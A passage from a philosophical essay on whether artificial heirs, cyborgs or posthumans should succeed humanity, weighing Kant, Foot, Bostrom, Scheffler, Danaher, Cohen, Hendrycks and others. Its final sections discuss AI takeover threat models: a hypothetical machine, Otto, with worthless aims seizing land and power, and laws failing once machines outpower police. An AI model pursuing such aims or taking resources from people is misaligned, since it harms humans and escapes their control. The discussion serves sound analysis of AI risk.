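A machine that could really act on moral principles would therefore have dignity, and people would wrong it by treating it as a mere tool. Kant's view gives us no reason to prefer human beings to such a machine, but it doesn't support step 6 either. If dignity has no equivalent, ten machines do not outweigh one person, and nobody may sacrifice her to make room for them. This protects people who exist but gives little guidance on whether the next rational beings should be babies or machines, so a Kantian could think we have no duty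 to choose either.

Habermas accepts much of Kant's view but thinks dignity exists only between people who hold one another to shared rules. It is not something a person has by nature, like intelligence or blue eyes. In his view, newborn babies become full persons by joining a community that talks to them. He compares moral rules to a porous shell that protects vulnerable bodies and the people who live in them.

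Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* takes Habermas's ethics of the species to cover all rational beings who use language. On that reading, a machine that talked with us and kept its promises might belong to the moral community. But if Habermas is right that morality exists to protect vulnerable beings who depend on one another, a powerful machine that had back-up copies, could not be hurt and depended on nobody would have little need of that protection. A fragile robot that needed friends would have a better claim to membership.

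### What is good for a being of a certain kind

The British philosopher Philippa Foot, an atheist, and the American philosopher Michael Thompson revived Aristotle's idea that what is good for a living thing depends on its kind. In simplified form, their reasoning goes:

*The S does F. This S does not do F. So this S is defective in that respect.*

"The wolf hunts in packs" is a statement of the required sort. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective, even if it gets plenty of food. These statements are not about averages, so "the mayfly breeds before it dies" is true even if most mayflies die too young to breed. Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that moral faults are also natural defects of this sort. Human beings need to rely on one another's promises, so a person who breaks them without hesitation is defective as a human being.

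The New Atlantis article *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* takes a related approach, listing goods that fulfil human beings because they are rational animals: life and health, knowledge, beauty, skilled work and play, friendship, marriage and a just community. It also includes harmony within oneself and with transcendent sources of meaning, "if any exist". A non-believer could accept nearly all of this list.

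This approach partly answers Hume, because facts about what wolves or people need already involve a standard. But the standard applies only within a kind. A wolf that can't make honey is not a failed bee, and a person who forgets things is not a failed machine, so nobody can get to step 6 by measuring people and machines on one scale. However, a standard for good wolves doesn't show that there ought to be wolves. The Aristotelian view likewise describes how human beings can live well, but doesn't settle whether more human beings should come after them.

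Someone might argue that human beings have children by nature, so a generation that chose artificial heirs instead would be defective. Foot would not have accepted this without further argument. She thought that being unable to reproduce is a defect, but choosing not to have children need not be one, because there is more to a good human life than survival and reproduction.

### Bostrom's posthuman dignity

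Bostrom thinks Fukuyama connects dignity too closely with being human, and he distinguishes two senses of the word. Dignity can mean moral status, in particular the right to a basic level of respect, or it can mean excellence or nobility, which some people have much more of than others. He argues that posthumans could have dignity in both senses and might be more admirable than any of us.

Fukuyama fears that if we stop treating dignity as uniquely human, some people will lose the status they have now. Bostrom replies that we can extend moral status to some without taking it from others, as Western societies did when they extended it to men without property, women and people who are not white. He hopes to extend it to all who need it, whether "flesh or silicon".

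Bostrom also thinks we have already changed a great deal. We read, live in cities, drive cars and live much longer than our ancestors did. A hunter-gatherer might consider us posthuman, but we have not lost our dignity. In his view, dignity depends on what we are and what we could become, not on where we came from.

These are good replies to anyone who thinks that posthumans would have to be degraded, but they do not show that we should create posthumans. A couple can agree that a third child would have as much dignity as the first two and still decide to stop at two. Bostrom does not argue that humans should disappear. He wants people to decide for themselves and their children whether to use enhancements, and he thinks that human and posthuman dignity are compatible.

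Rubin argues that enthusiasts for enhancement make the word "dignity" meaningless by finding human dignity in our constant effort to overcome what we are. If any freely chosen change is dignified, then it was dignified for a man who called himself Cat Man to get tattoos and surgery to look like a cat. Rubin adds that if posthumans were as far beyond us as we are beyond bacteria, we would have to take it on faith that their world was good.

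For Bostrom, moral status does not depend on overcoming anything, so Rubin's objection does not affect this part of his case. It is more troubling for the claim that posthumans might be nobler than we are. If "nobler" means kinder and more honest, we can understand and hope for that, but we are then judging posthumans by human standards. If it means only having qualities we could never understand, we would have no reason to call those qualities excellent.

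### The central nervous system and remainder humanism

William Stewart offers a biological reason for human beings to stay in charge. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, he accepts that machines may overtake us on almost every measure, but argues as follows:

1. Our central nervous system lets us feel pain, fear and love throughout the body.
2. Only a being with such feelings can fully understand what its actions do to others.
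3. Only a being with that understanding can develop an ethics that lasts.
4. Only a being with such an ethics is fit to lead.
5. Nobody can manufacture or simulate a central nervous system, because it has to grow.
6. So machines will never be as fit to lead as we are, even if they become conscious.

Stewart compares a machine that imitates empathy to a psychopath, who can seem caring without caring at all. This is a good reason not to trust a machine just because it sounds kind. But psychopaths have central nervous systems too, so having one is not enough to make someone care. Caring about others seems to be what matters, and Stewart needs to show that only a nervous system could produce it, which he largely takes for granted.

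Even if he is right, engineers might learn to grow a nervous system. A being with laboratory-grown nerves and an electronic memory would meet his condition, and so would a gene-edited superhuman. So this is a reason to prefer leaders who can feel, whether or not they are human. Stewart also writes that the universe has "invested" more than three billion years in us. If he means this literally, he is attributing a purpose to the universe, as some successionists do.

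Leif Weatherby might see Stewart's argument as another example of remainder humanism, because it relies on something that machines still lack. Weatherby explained the term while discussing his book *Language Machines* (2025) with Manley. Remainder humanists admit that a machine can do something but insist that we do it "better or more truly", which sets up a contest like John Henry's race against a steam drill in the American legend. When chatbots began to write fluently, for example, the linguist Emily Bender held that the essence of language is the speaker's intention. Weatherby thinks that many enthusiasts and prophets of doom make a similar mistake. They assume that machines will beat us at everything, and then ask what to do with the little we have left.

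This is a strong objection to valuing something *because* machines lack it. It is weaker against Stewart, who at least explains why feeling matters for leadership. Someone who values feeling for that reason has no reason to value it less if machines can feel too.

In The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper concludes that defending humanity requires a positive idea of what humanity is. He thinks Christians have one and many secular thinkers struggle to find one. Foot's approach might supply a secular one. Friendship and skilled work are good for creatures like us, and they would still be good for us if machines had friends and did better work, just as being able to walk is still good for us even though we have cars.

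### Replacing one part at a time

People may not have to choose between human beings and something else all at once. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, recalled the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, one at a time. Cowen mainly had institutions in mind, because he expects people to have to rebuild all of them around AI, but he mentioned that the body's molecules turn over too. The comparison only partly fits cyborgs, because new planks and molecules do the same job as the old ones, whereas many cyborg parts would do something new.

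Suppose that a woman called Elena makes these changes during a very long life:

1. She gets an artificial hip.
2. She has an antenna fixed to her skull that lets her hear colours.
3. She adds a chip that gives her a perfect memory and makes her reason much faster.
4. She takes a treatment that stops her ageing.
5. She installs a switch that turns off grief, fear and jealousy.
6. She replaces her brain cells one at a time with electronic parts that do the same work.
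7. She gives up her body and lives on as a computer program with back-up copies.

The artist Neil Harbisson already wears an antenna, which appears in his British passport photograph, and some people consider him the first officially recognised cyborg.

Bostrom would not consider any of these changes a loss just because it altered human nature. He would ask whether Elena had chosen it and whether her life was better. But he accepts that some changes could be debasing, so he could object to the switch if it made her callous.

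A Kantian would ask whether Elena could still govern herself. Kant himself was stricter about bodies. He thought it wrong to give away a healthy tooth for transplanting, though he allowed the amputation of a diseased foot. But his account of dignity does not depend on having a biological body. On that account, Elena would lose the most if the company that sold her the memory chip could use it to change her decisions, even if the rest of her was still flesh and blood.

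Habermas would object to less than one might expect, because Elena decides everything for herself. His argument would apply if she had the switch put into her daughter before birth. He is also uneasy about blurring the line between the nature we are and the equipment we give ourselves, and by the time Elena is a program, no such line remains.

Fukuyama supports therapy, so he would welcome the hip. The memory chip would start to trouble him if only the rich could afford it. He thinks longer lives are good for individuals but disastrous for society, because attitudes change mainly when older generations die. If Elena used the switch, she would lose part of Factor X itself. If she didn't use it, and her feelings survived the replacement of her brain cells, it is hard to see what he could say she had lost except the cells.

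It is also unclear whether Elena would still exist if she lived as a program. The roboticist Hans Moravec thinks that a person is a pattern, and that "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved." The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* objects that our longings and duties are bound up with our bodies. It suggests that the program might be related to Elena only as an adult is to the baby she once was. That comparison partly supports Moravec, because an adult is the same person as the baby, and few adults regret growing up. But even if Elena survived, she might lose her human nature, just as a tadpole survives becoming a frog but is no longer a tadpole.

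On Foot's view, the hip would help Elena do what human beings need to do, and the antenna would be a harmless extra. The switch would be different, because people grieve when someone they love dies, and a woman who felt nothing at her son's funeral would lack something that belongs to a good human life.

The loss could also happen so gradually that nobody noticed it. Suppose that each generation gives up 5% of its capacity for grief in return for some benefit. After twenty generations, the share that remains is:

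*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

Nearly two-thirds of the capacity would be gone, though no generation had given up more than a twentieth of what it inherited. After enough generations, Elena's descendants might be so different that they formed a new kind, with its own way of living well. Lacking grief would then be no more a defect in them than lacking wings is in us. So Foot's view could give Elena a reason to keep her grief without giving her descendants a reason to want it back.

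## Scheffler, Danaher and Cohen: whether artificial heirs would be enough

Elena might have a simpler reason than Foot's for wanting her descendants to go on grieving. She may be attached to particular people and customs, and to a history she is part of. Such a reason doesn't depend on God, but it might not be a reason to prefer human heirs either, if artificial ones would look after the same things.

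### Two ways for humanity to end

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler doesn't believe that anyone survives death. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the lectures on which he based his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

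Scheffler expects that most people would be horrified that the asteroid would destroy what they love, even though they won't be there to see it. He infers that we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that many people would decide whether the asteroid was good news on balance by weighing the joy it would end against the torture it would end. In his view, valuing something almost always involves wanting it to last.

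Many projects would also lose their point. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help patients only briefly. Today, a cancer researcher works happily even though she will probably die before anyone finds a cure. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of others matters more to us than our own.

The asteroid would kill our children and friends, so grief for them might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for over twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live a full life, but humanity is dying out. James imagines people sinking into apathy, losing interest even in sex, and lavishing attention on dolls and pets. Scheffler himself assumes only that people in that world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, though they would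 still want relief from pain and would probably still value their friends.

He admits this is a guess. People do put effort into things that won't last, such as ice sculptures, but an ice sculptor expects somebody to see the work and expects more winters to follow.

Scheffler doubts that people in the infertile world would mainly fear a lonely old age with nobody to nurse them. He finds it incredible that they would face the end of humanity calmly if we gave them robot carers. He is probably right about robots that only cook and change the sheets, but a robot that could enjoy a novel or finish a proof might console them more.

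### Danaher's artificial offspring

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, builds on Scheffler's idea:

1. The lives that continue after ours are an important source of meaning in our own.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to make it more likely that such lives will continue.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to secure this.
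5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher's model is Data, the android in *Star Trek* who builds himself a daughter. He thinks artificial offspring should perceive the world much as we do, care about similar things and take up similar projects. They should be sturdier than human beings but at most slightly cleverer, since minds far beyond ours might lose interest in what we had begun. He would let people go on having children too, and he thinks other considerations could outweigh his argument. Unlike Shiller, he argues for artificial offspring on the grounds that they would give our present lives more meaning.

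He has several reasons for thinking they would do this better than children. They could work tirelessly at science and art, and survive long journeys between the stars without food or oxygen. No woman would have to be pregnant with them, and an internal alarm could warn them of danger without causing pain.

Interstellar travel matters to Danaher partly because of an objection by the philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*. Johnston says that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which every generation relies on a later one to make its life worthwhile. Danaher doubts this, but thinks it would be prudent to have heirs who could last much longer than we can.

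Scheffler has a good reason to think this adds little. He recalls the film *Annie Hall*, in which nine-year-old Alvy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time, not forever. If so, Alvy's homework would be hardly more worthwhile if machines succeeded us and lasted a billion years than if humans lasted a hundred thousand.

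Danaher's sturdy heirs also wouldn't restore the point of the cancer research in Scheffler's own example. If they can't get cancer, they have no use for the researcher's cure. Cancer would disappear, but only because nobody was left who could get it, and that isn't what she was working toward.

Some philosophers think the value of raising children depends on the children's vulnerability. Danaher answers that artificial offspring could still suffer accidents and attacks. He then changes the asteroid story so that the next generation consists entirely of androids like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after your death. He expects we would despair just as much, and concludes that we can be "equally invested" in artificial heirs.

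That doesn't follow. A childless man might be devastated to learn that his nephew will die young. His grief shows that he loves his nephew, but not that having a nephew is as good for him as having a son would be. To find out whether artificial heirs would be as good as human ones, we have to imagine having to choose between them.

Danaher also says little about whether the heirs would feel anything. He would judge this by how they behaved, but a machine that learned by imitating us would act as if it had feelings whether or not it did.

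Scheffler also imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity will continue. He thinks they would not see the drug as a good way to make their lives matter again, because they want there to be future people, not just to feel sure that there will be. If artificial heirs felt nothing, they might comfort us much as the drug would.

### The infertile world with heirs in it

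Suppose, then, that the heirs are conscious. Humanity has become infertile, but thousands of artificial people already live among us. They play Schubert, look for dark matter and argue about who was the greatest goalkeeper, and they will keep doing so after the last human being dies.

Artificial heirs would restore much of people's reason to continue their work. A physicist could leave her theory to colleagues who would test it, and a composer would still have an audience. A historian of the Bulgarian army, one of Scheffler's examples of someone who might lose heart, would have as many readers as before, perhaps more.

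Artificial heirs would do less for a couple who had hoped for a baby. They might grow fond of an artificial child but would still have lost something they wanted. A midwife would have nobody to train. Some traditions would continue in an altered form, because a dancer's leap is less impressive in a body that a factory can make stronger, and a recipe means little to those who don't eat.

Scheffler considers a similar case in a footnote, where human beings disappear and a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly emerges. He thinks the new species might give us some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts that their emergence would seem "just as good". One of his reasons is that we want to feel at home in the future, as though it were a party we had to leave early and not a gathering of strangers.

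But artificial people who had grown up among us would not be strangers. A widow who had talked to one every evening for thirty years would leave behind a friend who knew her well and would miss her. She might feel more at home in that future than in one full of human beings who had forgotten her language. So this reason counts much less against the heirs Danaher describes than against a species that had never lived among us.

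The people alive as humanity ends would bear most of the remaining losses. The heirs might miss us, but they would have one another. If Scheffler is right that events after our deaths can matter to us, some of the dead, such as a farmer who planted an orchard for her great-great-grandchildren, would lose something too.

Nobody in this story chose infertility, whereas people who can have children but create artificial heirs instead would bring these losses on themselves. Scheffler's examples therefore support creating artificial heirs as insurance against extinction much more than creating them in place of children.

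### Cohen's bias in favour of what exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a kind of conservatism in *Rescuing conservatism*. He argues for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it.

His argument depends on a distinction between valuing a thing and valuing the value it carries. I value a ten-pound note only for the value it carries, so I would gladly swap it for a twenty. Someone who valued an old church only in this way would let a developer replace it with a more beautiful one, but someone who valued the church itself, as the particular valuable thing it is, would have a reason to refuse.

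Cohen also describes *personal* valuing, in which a thing matters to someone because of their special relation to it. For example, a plain church may matter to a couple because they married there. He also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their wishes. This might count against designing heirs at all.

Personal valuing gives only partial reasons, since the couple cannot expect a stranger to share their feelings about the church. But if the church is valuable in itself, even a visiting Martian would have a reason not to demolish it. The Martian would likewise have a reason to keep human beings if they were valuable in themselves and already here, even if they were no wiser or happier than machines. This challenges step 4 of the argument for successors, because it gives anyone a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend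 on humanity having more of some feature than its replacements.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who cares only about outcomes can explain the cases differently, by counting historical significance as a kind of value. A composer's own manuscript is worth more than a clean printed copy because of its history. On this account, humanity's long past adds to its value, but enough happiness elsewhere could outweigh that value. Artificial heirs would also have a history, which would begin with ours.

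*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022) prefers to explain the bias by our concern for things that can fare well or badly, which include people but not churches. This concern would give us a strong reason not to kill someone to make room for a happier person, but little reason to object to a peaceful extinction, unless humanity itself can fare badly when no individual human does. *‘Humanity’* observes that people talk about humanity almost as though it were a corporate body, separate from its members. But it is hard to say what would be bad for such a body if it was bad for none of its members.

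### Large gains and serious flaws

Cohen doesn't say how strong the bias should be. In a passage that Harry quotes, he asks readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as "non-absolute". Suppose we give it a fixed size, *b*, and replace something only if:

*value of the new thing − value of the old thing > b*

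If a church is worth 100 and *b* is 20, we should refuse a new church worth 110 but accept one worth 200. In the invented example given earlier for Shiller's argument, humanity's welfare came to 6,000, and replacement produced 35,500. To rule out replacement, *b* would have to be at least 29,500. A bias that large, nearly five times the welfare of everyone alive, is hard to justify.

But in that example, keeping a small human community lowered the total by only 1,500, so a bias of more than 1,500 would justify keeping the community. Cohen's view supports keeping *some* human beings much better than it supports keeping human beings in charge.

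A fixed bias also has odd results. Suppose that builders offer a church worth 115, then one worth 130, then one worth 145. Someone who has a church worth 100 should refuse the first offer, and someone who already had the first or second new church should refuse the next, because no single step gains more than 20. But the person with the church worth 100 could accept a direct offer of the one worth 145. Applied to people, the rule would forbid modest improvements to human beings but permit replacing them entirely with something much better. To avoid this, the bias should depend on how much of the existing thing would be lost, so that it is weaker against replacing a church's roof than against demolishing the church.

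This matters for cyborg successors. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) develops Cohen's remarks into a new argument against enhancing human beings. The argument would apply to some changes more than others. A drug that prevented dementia would preserve memories and characters that people already value. Elena's switch for turning off grief would destroy something, even if it made her happier.

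The bias protects only what has value, so nobody has to preserve a torture chamber just because it is old. Mixed cases are harder, such as a steelworks that a town loves but that poisons its river. Cohen's view gives the town a reason to keep the steelworks and clean up the river, but if it can't do both, the town may have to close the steelworks. Human beings are a mixed case too, if Fukuyama is right that our good traits are closely connected to our bad ones.

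Cohen's bias also favours the forests and species that human beings destroy, since they already exist. If gentler successors would save the whales, someone who shared Cohen's view would have to count that in the successors' favour.

### Value to sustain and value to rescue

Mogensen groups Cohen with Johann Frick, who values humanity for its own sake. Frick calls this *final* value in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) and explores the idea that sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to it.

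Valuing humanity doesn't require wanting as many people as possible. Someone who values the Welsh language wants it to survive, but needn't want it to have a trillion speakers. In the same way, someone who values humanity needn't favor machines because four times as many of them could live on the same resources.

A critic of Shiller might prefer to say that creating happy beings makes the world neither better nor worse, a view called the intuition of neutrality. Frick discusses an objection to it from the philosopher John Broome, which an invented example can illustrate. Compare three futures:

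- **A:** Humans carry on alone.
- **B:** The same humans have equally good lives, and there is also a machine with a welfare of 60.
- **C:** The machine has a welfare of 90, but the humans lose 10 between them.

If the intuition is right, B is neither better nor worse than A. C is better than B, because the same beings exist in both and the machine gains more than the humans lose. So if C were worse than A, B would be worse than A too, which contradicts the intuition. C therefore can't be worse than A, even though the humans have lost something and adding the machine was supposed to be neutral. The machine's existence has cancelled a real loss to human beings, and Broome calls this sort of neutrality greedy. Someone who relies on it to dismiss the happiness of machines may also overlook what people lose.

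Frick's appeal to final value doesn't depend on the intuition, but it requires an account of what has to survive. According to *‘Humanity’*, Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer. The comparison with languages shows why the question is hard. Nobody now grows up speaking Latin, but Italian developed from it without a break. If humanity is like a language, artificial heirs might be to us as Italian is to Latin, and people could reasonably disagree about whether humanity had survived.

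In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose artificial heirs as a last resort. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if a slow disaster such as climate change brought us close to extinction, they think we should build humanoid robots that learn our best characteristics by imitation. These robots should be at least conscious or rational. Even if they felt nothing, they could preserve human knowledge as a gift for any alien visitors.

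We can accept machines as our successors in a disaster without thinking that they are better than human beings. But Lavazza and Vilaça base our value on features that machines might share. If only those features matter, it is unclear why we should wait for a disaster before handing over to machines that have more of them. Cohen's distinction provides an answer, because we can value the existing bearers of those features as well as the features themselves. An unconscious archive would be a poor substitute for either, though better than nothing if visitors ever came.

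### Patterns that nobody else carries

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks tries to express irreplaceability in mathematics. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that an agent should care about each being's welfare in proportion to how far that being carries the agent's own pattern, such as its memories, relationships and values. He applies the same idea to communities:

*concern = the sum, over all beings, of connectedness × welfare*

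If each piece of the pattern is independent of the rest, the connectedness it provides is divided equally among the beings that carry it. Common knowledge therefore adds very little to each carrier's connectedness, while a memory that only one person has counts fully toward that person's. Hendrycks illustrates this with the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Shredding 999 of them would leave the play intact, but shredding the last one would destroy it.

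He thinks this blocks the replacement of humanity by vast numbers of cheap, contented machines. To see how, suppose that a community's pattern has ten equal pieces. Two are generic, such as arithmetic, and eight are its own songs, jokes and memories. The human members carry all ten, and each has a welfare of 60, so the community's score is 60. Strangers with a welfare of 90 who carry only the two generic pieces would score:

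*0.2 × 90 = 18*

A trillion of them would score no more, because they would share the same credit.

But machines that had learned all the community's songs, jokes and memories would score 90. Even if they carried only 70% of its pattern, they would score higher than the human community, since 0.7 × 90 is 63. Under this formula, replacing people with strangers would be worse than keeping them, but replacing them with happier heirs who know them well could be better.

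Hendrycks does not want artificial heirs to replace people. He says that a living being is the densest carrier of its own pattern, that information degrades as it passes between carriers, and that society should take in new minds only as fast as they can form real ties with it. These precautions are sensible, but information also degrades as it passes from parents to children. Few people know the jokes their great-great-grandparents told, whereas a machine with a good archive might preserve them all. If what matters is that our pattern survives, artificial heirs could preserve it better than our own descendants.

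### Children who grow up among successors

Attachments also change from one generation to the next. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases Cohen's bias on the fact that people become attached to things in their lives and suffer when they lose them. This is a reason to favour a thing somebody is attached to over one nobody is attached to, though Quigley defends keeping the old thing only when the replacement is no more than *somewhat* better.

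On this account, much depends on when people face the choice. Today nearly everyone's deepest attachments are to other human beings. But a girl born two centuries from now, in one of the last human families, might have an artificial teacher, doctor and best friend. She may still love her parents and be proud of being human, yet be no more troubled by the end of humanity than most people today are by their surname dying out.

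If humanity has final value, as Frick thinks, her indifference would not remove the reason to sustain it, just as a painting doesn't lose its value when its owner gets bored with it. If the reason comes only from attachment, it would fade as her attachments changed. People today could still care about what happens in her time, as Scheffler's examples suggest, but they couldn't expect her to share their reason.

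By then, Cohen's bias would support keeping the successors too, because they would be valuable, they would exist, and people would love them. If someone offered the girl a world run entirely by human beings again in exchange for her teacher, her doctor and her best friend, she would have the same kind of reason to refuse that people now have to keep their children and friends rather than make room for better machines.

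## Carlsmith and Hanson: whether a godless universe gives us reason to trust our successors

Most of the machines in these arguments, like the artificial teacher of the girl in the last human family, have been kind or wise, or have at least shared our interests, because the people making the arguments described them that way. A believer who thinks that a good God watches over history may have some reason to expect such successors that a person who thinks nobody is in charge lacks. For the non-believer, step 2 of the argument for successors, that there is no God, may be a reason to doubt step 6, that it would be better if the successors carried civilisation on.

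### Mistrusting nature

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska for thirteen summers. Treadwell petted the bears, told them he loved them and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The film-maker Werner Herzog, who studied Treadwell's footage, saw only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" in the bears' faces.

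In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), Carlsmith uses "shallow atheism" for the view that no perfect God made the world. Someone can hold that view and still trust nature or human reason to make things turn out well. A deep atheist mistrusts these too, especially nature and bare intelligence (intelligence apart from the aims it serves).

If a perfect God made everything, then whatever exists must be good, even if we can't see how. Without such a God, we have no reason to assume this. Carlsmith compares a godless universe to a shaken box of sand. If only a sandcastle would count as good, you should expect to open the lid and find just sand, which is neither good nor evil.

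The comparison depends on what one values, as Carlsmith admits. If goodness were only the absence of suffering, nearly every box of sand would be fine, because sand doesn't suffer. Evidence can also quickly outweigh a starting guess. Most people aren't called Joe, for example, but you would believe Carlsmith if he told you that was his name. So a deep atheist can trust a sister who has kept her promises for thirty years, but won't assume without evidence that things will turn out well.

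In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) points out that the term "deep atheism" is awkward, because a person could believe fervently in a cruel or chaotic God. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis feared something like this after his wife died of cancer. An atheist may therefore trust the universe more than a believer does. Even belief in a good God offers limited reassurance, since a God who lets free people do terrible things might let free machines do them too.

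### Cleverness without kindness

Carlsmith's main example of a deep atheist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears that AI will kill everyone. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Intelligence helps a mind to understand the world and get what it wants.
2. It does not supply the mind's basic aims, which come from whatever formed it, such as evolution or an engineer's training methods.
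3. So a mind could be far more intelligent than ours and have aims that we would find worthless.
4. If a mind is powerful enough to control the future, even a small error in its aims could ruin that future.
5. So we can't expect a good future from more intelligent successors unless they inherit human values in detail.

In support of the second step, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at bad aims. An engineer's bridge may fall if she is wrong about the strength of steel, but it won't fall just because she built it where nobody will want to cross.

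Suppose a company can finish only one of two machines, Iris or Otto. Either could run a city better than any mayor and design drugs that no chemist would think of. Iris cares whether others suffer and what they want, while Otto cares only about calculating prime numbers. Otto isn't cruel, and it knows exactly what people mean by kindness, so it would get full marks in an ethics exam.

Someone who valued only intelligence would have no reason to choose between Iris and Otto. A deep atheist would choose Iris, because Otto's intelligence doesn't make it safe. People use land and electricity that Otto could use for its calculations, and the more intelligent Otto is, the more easily it could take those resources from them.

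Yudkowsky thinks that even concern for others might not be enough. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might repeat a single perfect experience for ever. A mind that valued only the feeling of friendship or discovery might enjoy those feelings without having any friends or discovering anything. A mind that didn't value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Iris might make the second mistake and put everyone into a pleasant dream.

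A simple formula, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows what he means by calling value fragile. Score a future from 0 to 1 on each of three things, and multiply:

*worth = variety × contact with reality × conscious experience*

A future that scores 1, 1 and 0 is worth nothing if we multiply the scores, but two-thirds of a perfect future if we average them. Yudkowsky thinks several human values work more like multiplication, though he doesn't say that all of them do.

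Carlsmith describes another reason to worry about small errors, which is that two aims can agree in ordinary cases but conflict in extreme ones. A school that tries a little harder to raise its exam marks will probably teach its pupils more, but one that would do anything to raise them might steal the exam papers.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight. He mentions Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples all involve very specific differences from human values, so other small differences might do much less damage. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss. Most people would find it a sad waste, but it is a stretch to call it worthless.

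### Values, not bodies

Yudkowsky is defending human values, not human bodies or genes. He would welcome a galactic civilisation full of "strange beings who look nothing like me even in their own imaginations", but he thinks we will get one only if human values shape it. On his view, Iris would be a better successor than a human descendant who cared only about prime numbers. So Larry Page's charge of speciesism does not apply to him.

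Against the charge that it is provincial to want human values to last, Yudkowsky argues that hoping for a wonderful alien future also expresses a human value. Otto has no such hope. Even if there is no cosmic point of view from which Otto's calculations are worthless, people can still prefer a future with love and curiosity.

But human values include partiality. If machines inherited our values in detail, they might put their own offspring before ours. People have human values and have often killed one another over land. So successors could pass Yudkowsky's test and still be dangerous to us.

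### Hanson on strange descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that fear of AI has a lot to do with seeing humans and AIs as "us" and "them". After recording conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, including Daniel Faggella, he wrote in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) that the best single explanation he could find for their disagreements was that "some of us 'other' the AIs more".

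Hanson points out that human values have changed enormously through history, and he expects them to change faster in future even without AI. New technology might alter our descendants' minds, and they might have values we would hate. They will take over positions of power from older generations, as young people always have, and might do so violently. He asks why we should worry more about our artificial descendants than about these human ones.

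Hanson also thinks that law and competition keep the peace among people more than goodwill does, and he expects the same forces to restrain machines. He expects early AIs to share many of our habits and values because companies will build them to do human jobs. He compares making them to settling other planets, with civilisation spreading into new kinds of mind instead of new places. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice and partly to a dislike of change, made worse by our ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

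Hanson notes that people who expect AIs to be deceptive also tend to think that AIs will band together against us and that their experiences matter less than ours. He takes this as evidence of partiality. The pattern does need explaining, but Hanson admits that the cause can run both ways, since people might take sides against AIs because they have concluded that AIs are dangerous. Similarly, a man who thinks his new neighbour is a burglar will probably also think that the neighbour lies and has criminal friends, and he may have good evidence for all three beliefs.

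Hanson would say that we have no more reason to fear Otto than a great-grandchild with equally strange aims. Carlsmith could agree and add that we should then fear both. Otto would be no safer if human values also drifted until our descendants made a world we would find worthless.

The history Hanson relies on is also ambiguous. Carlsmith asks what Aristotle, who defended slavery, would think of its abolition if we could explain our reasons to him. If he would come to agree with us, then he had reason to want the change, and it is no precedent for changes we would hate even after careful thought. If he would still be horrified, he had a reason to try to prevent it. Our being glad that he didn't prevent it proves little, because nearly any beings would be glad that their own values had won.

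Carlsmith also doubts that doing human jobs would give machines human values, or that our laws would protect us once machines held most of the power. A shopkeeper can rely on the law against theft because the police are stronger than the thieves. If Otto were stronger than the police, it would need some other reason to leave us alone.

### When the mistrust spreads to other people

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Hanson has noticed a real problem. If small differences in values are disastrous when a mind has enough power, other people's values might be disastrous too, since nobody else shares mine exactly.

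In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith compares a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible with one who cares only about reducing suffering. They may give to the same charities and enjoy arguing with each other. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, and the second might empty it so that nobody could ever suffer again.

The same reasoning applies to my future self. Reading a book or falling in love might shift my values slightly. If only exactly the right values will do, I can't trust anyone but my present self to rule the universe, not even the person I will be next year.

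Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He uses it to show that some part of the reasoning must be wrong. Perhaps people would agree if they all thought carefully enough, but nobody has shown this. Perhaps value is less fragile than Yudkowsky fears. Or perhaps the mistake is to ask how the future would go if a single mind controlled all of it.

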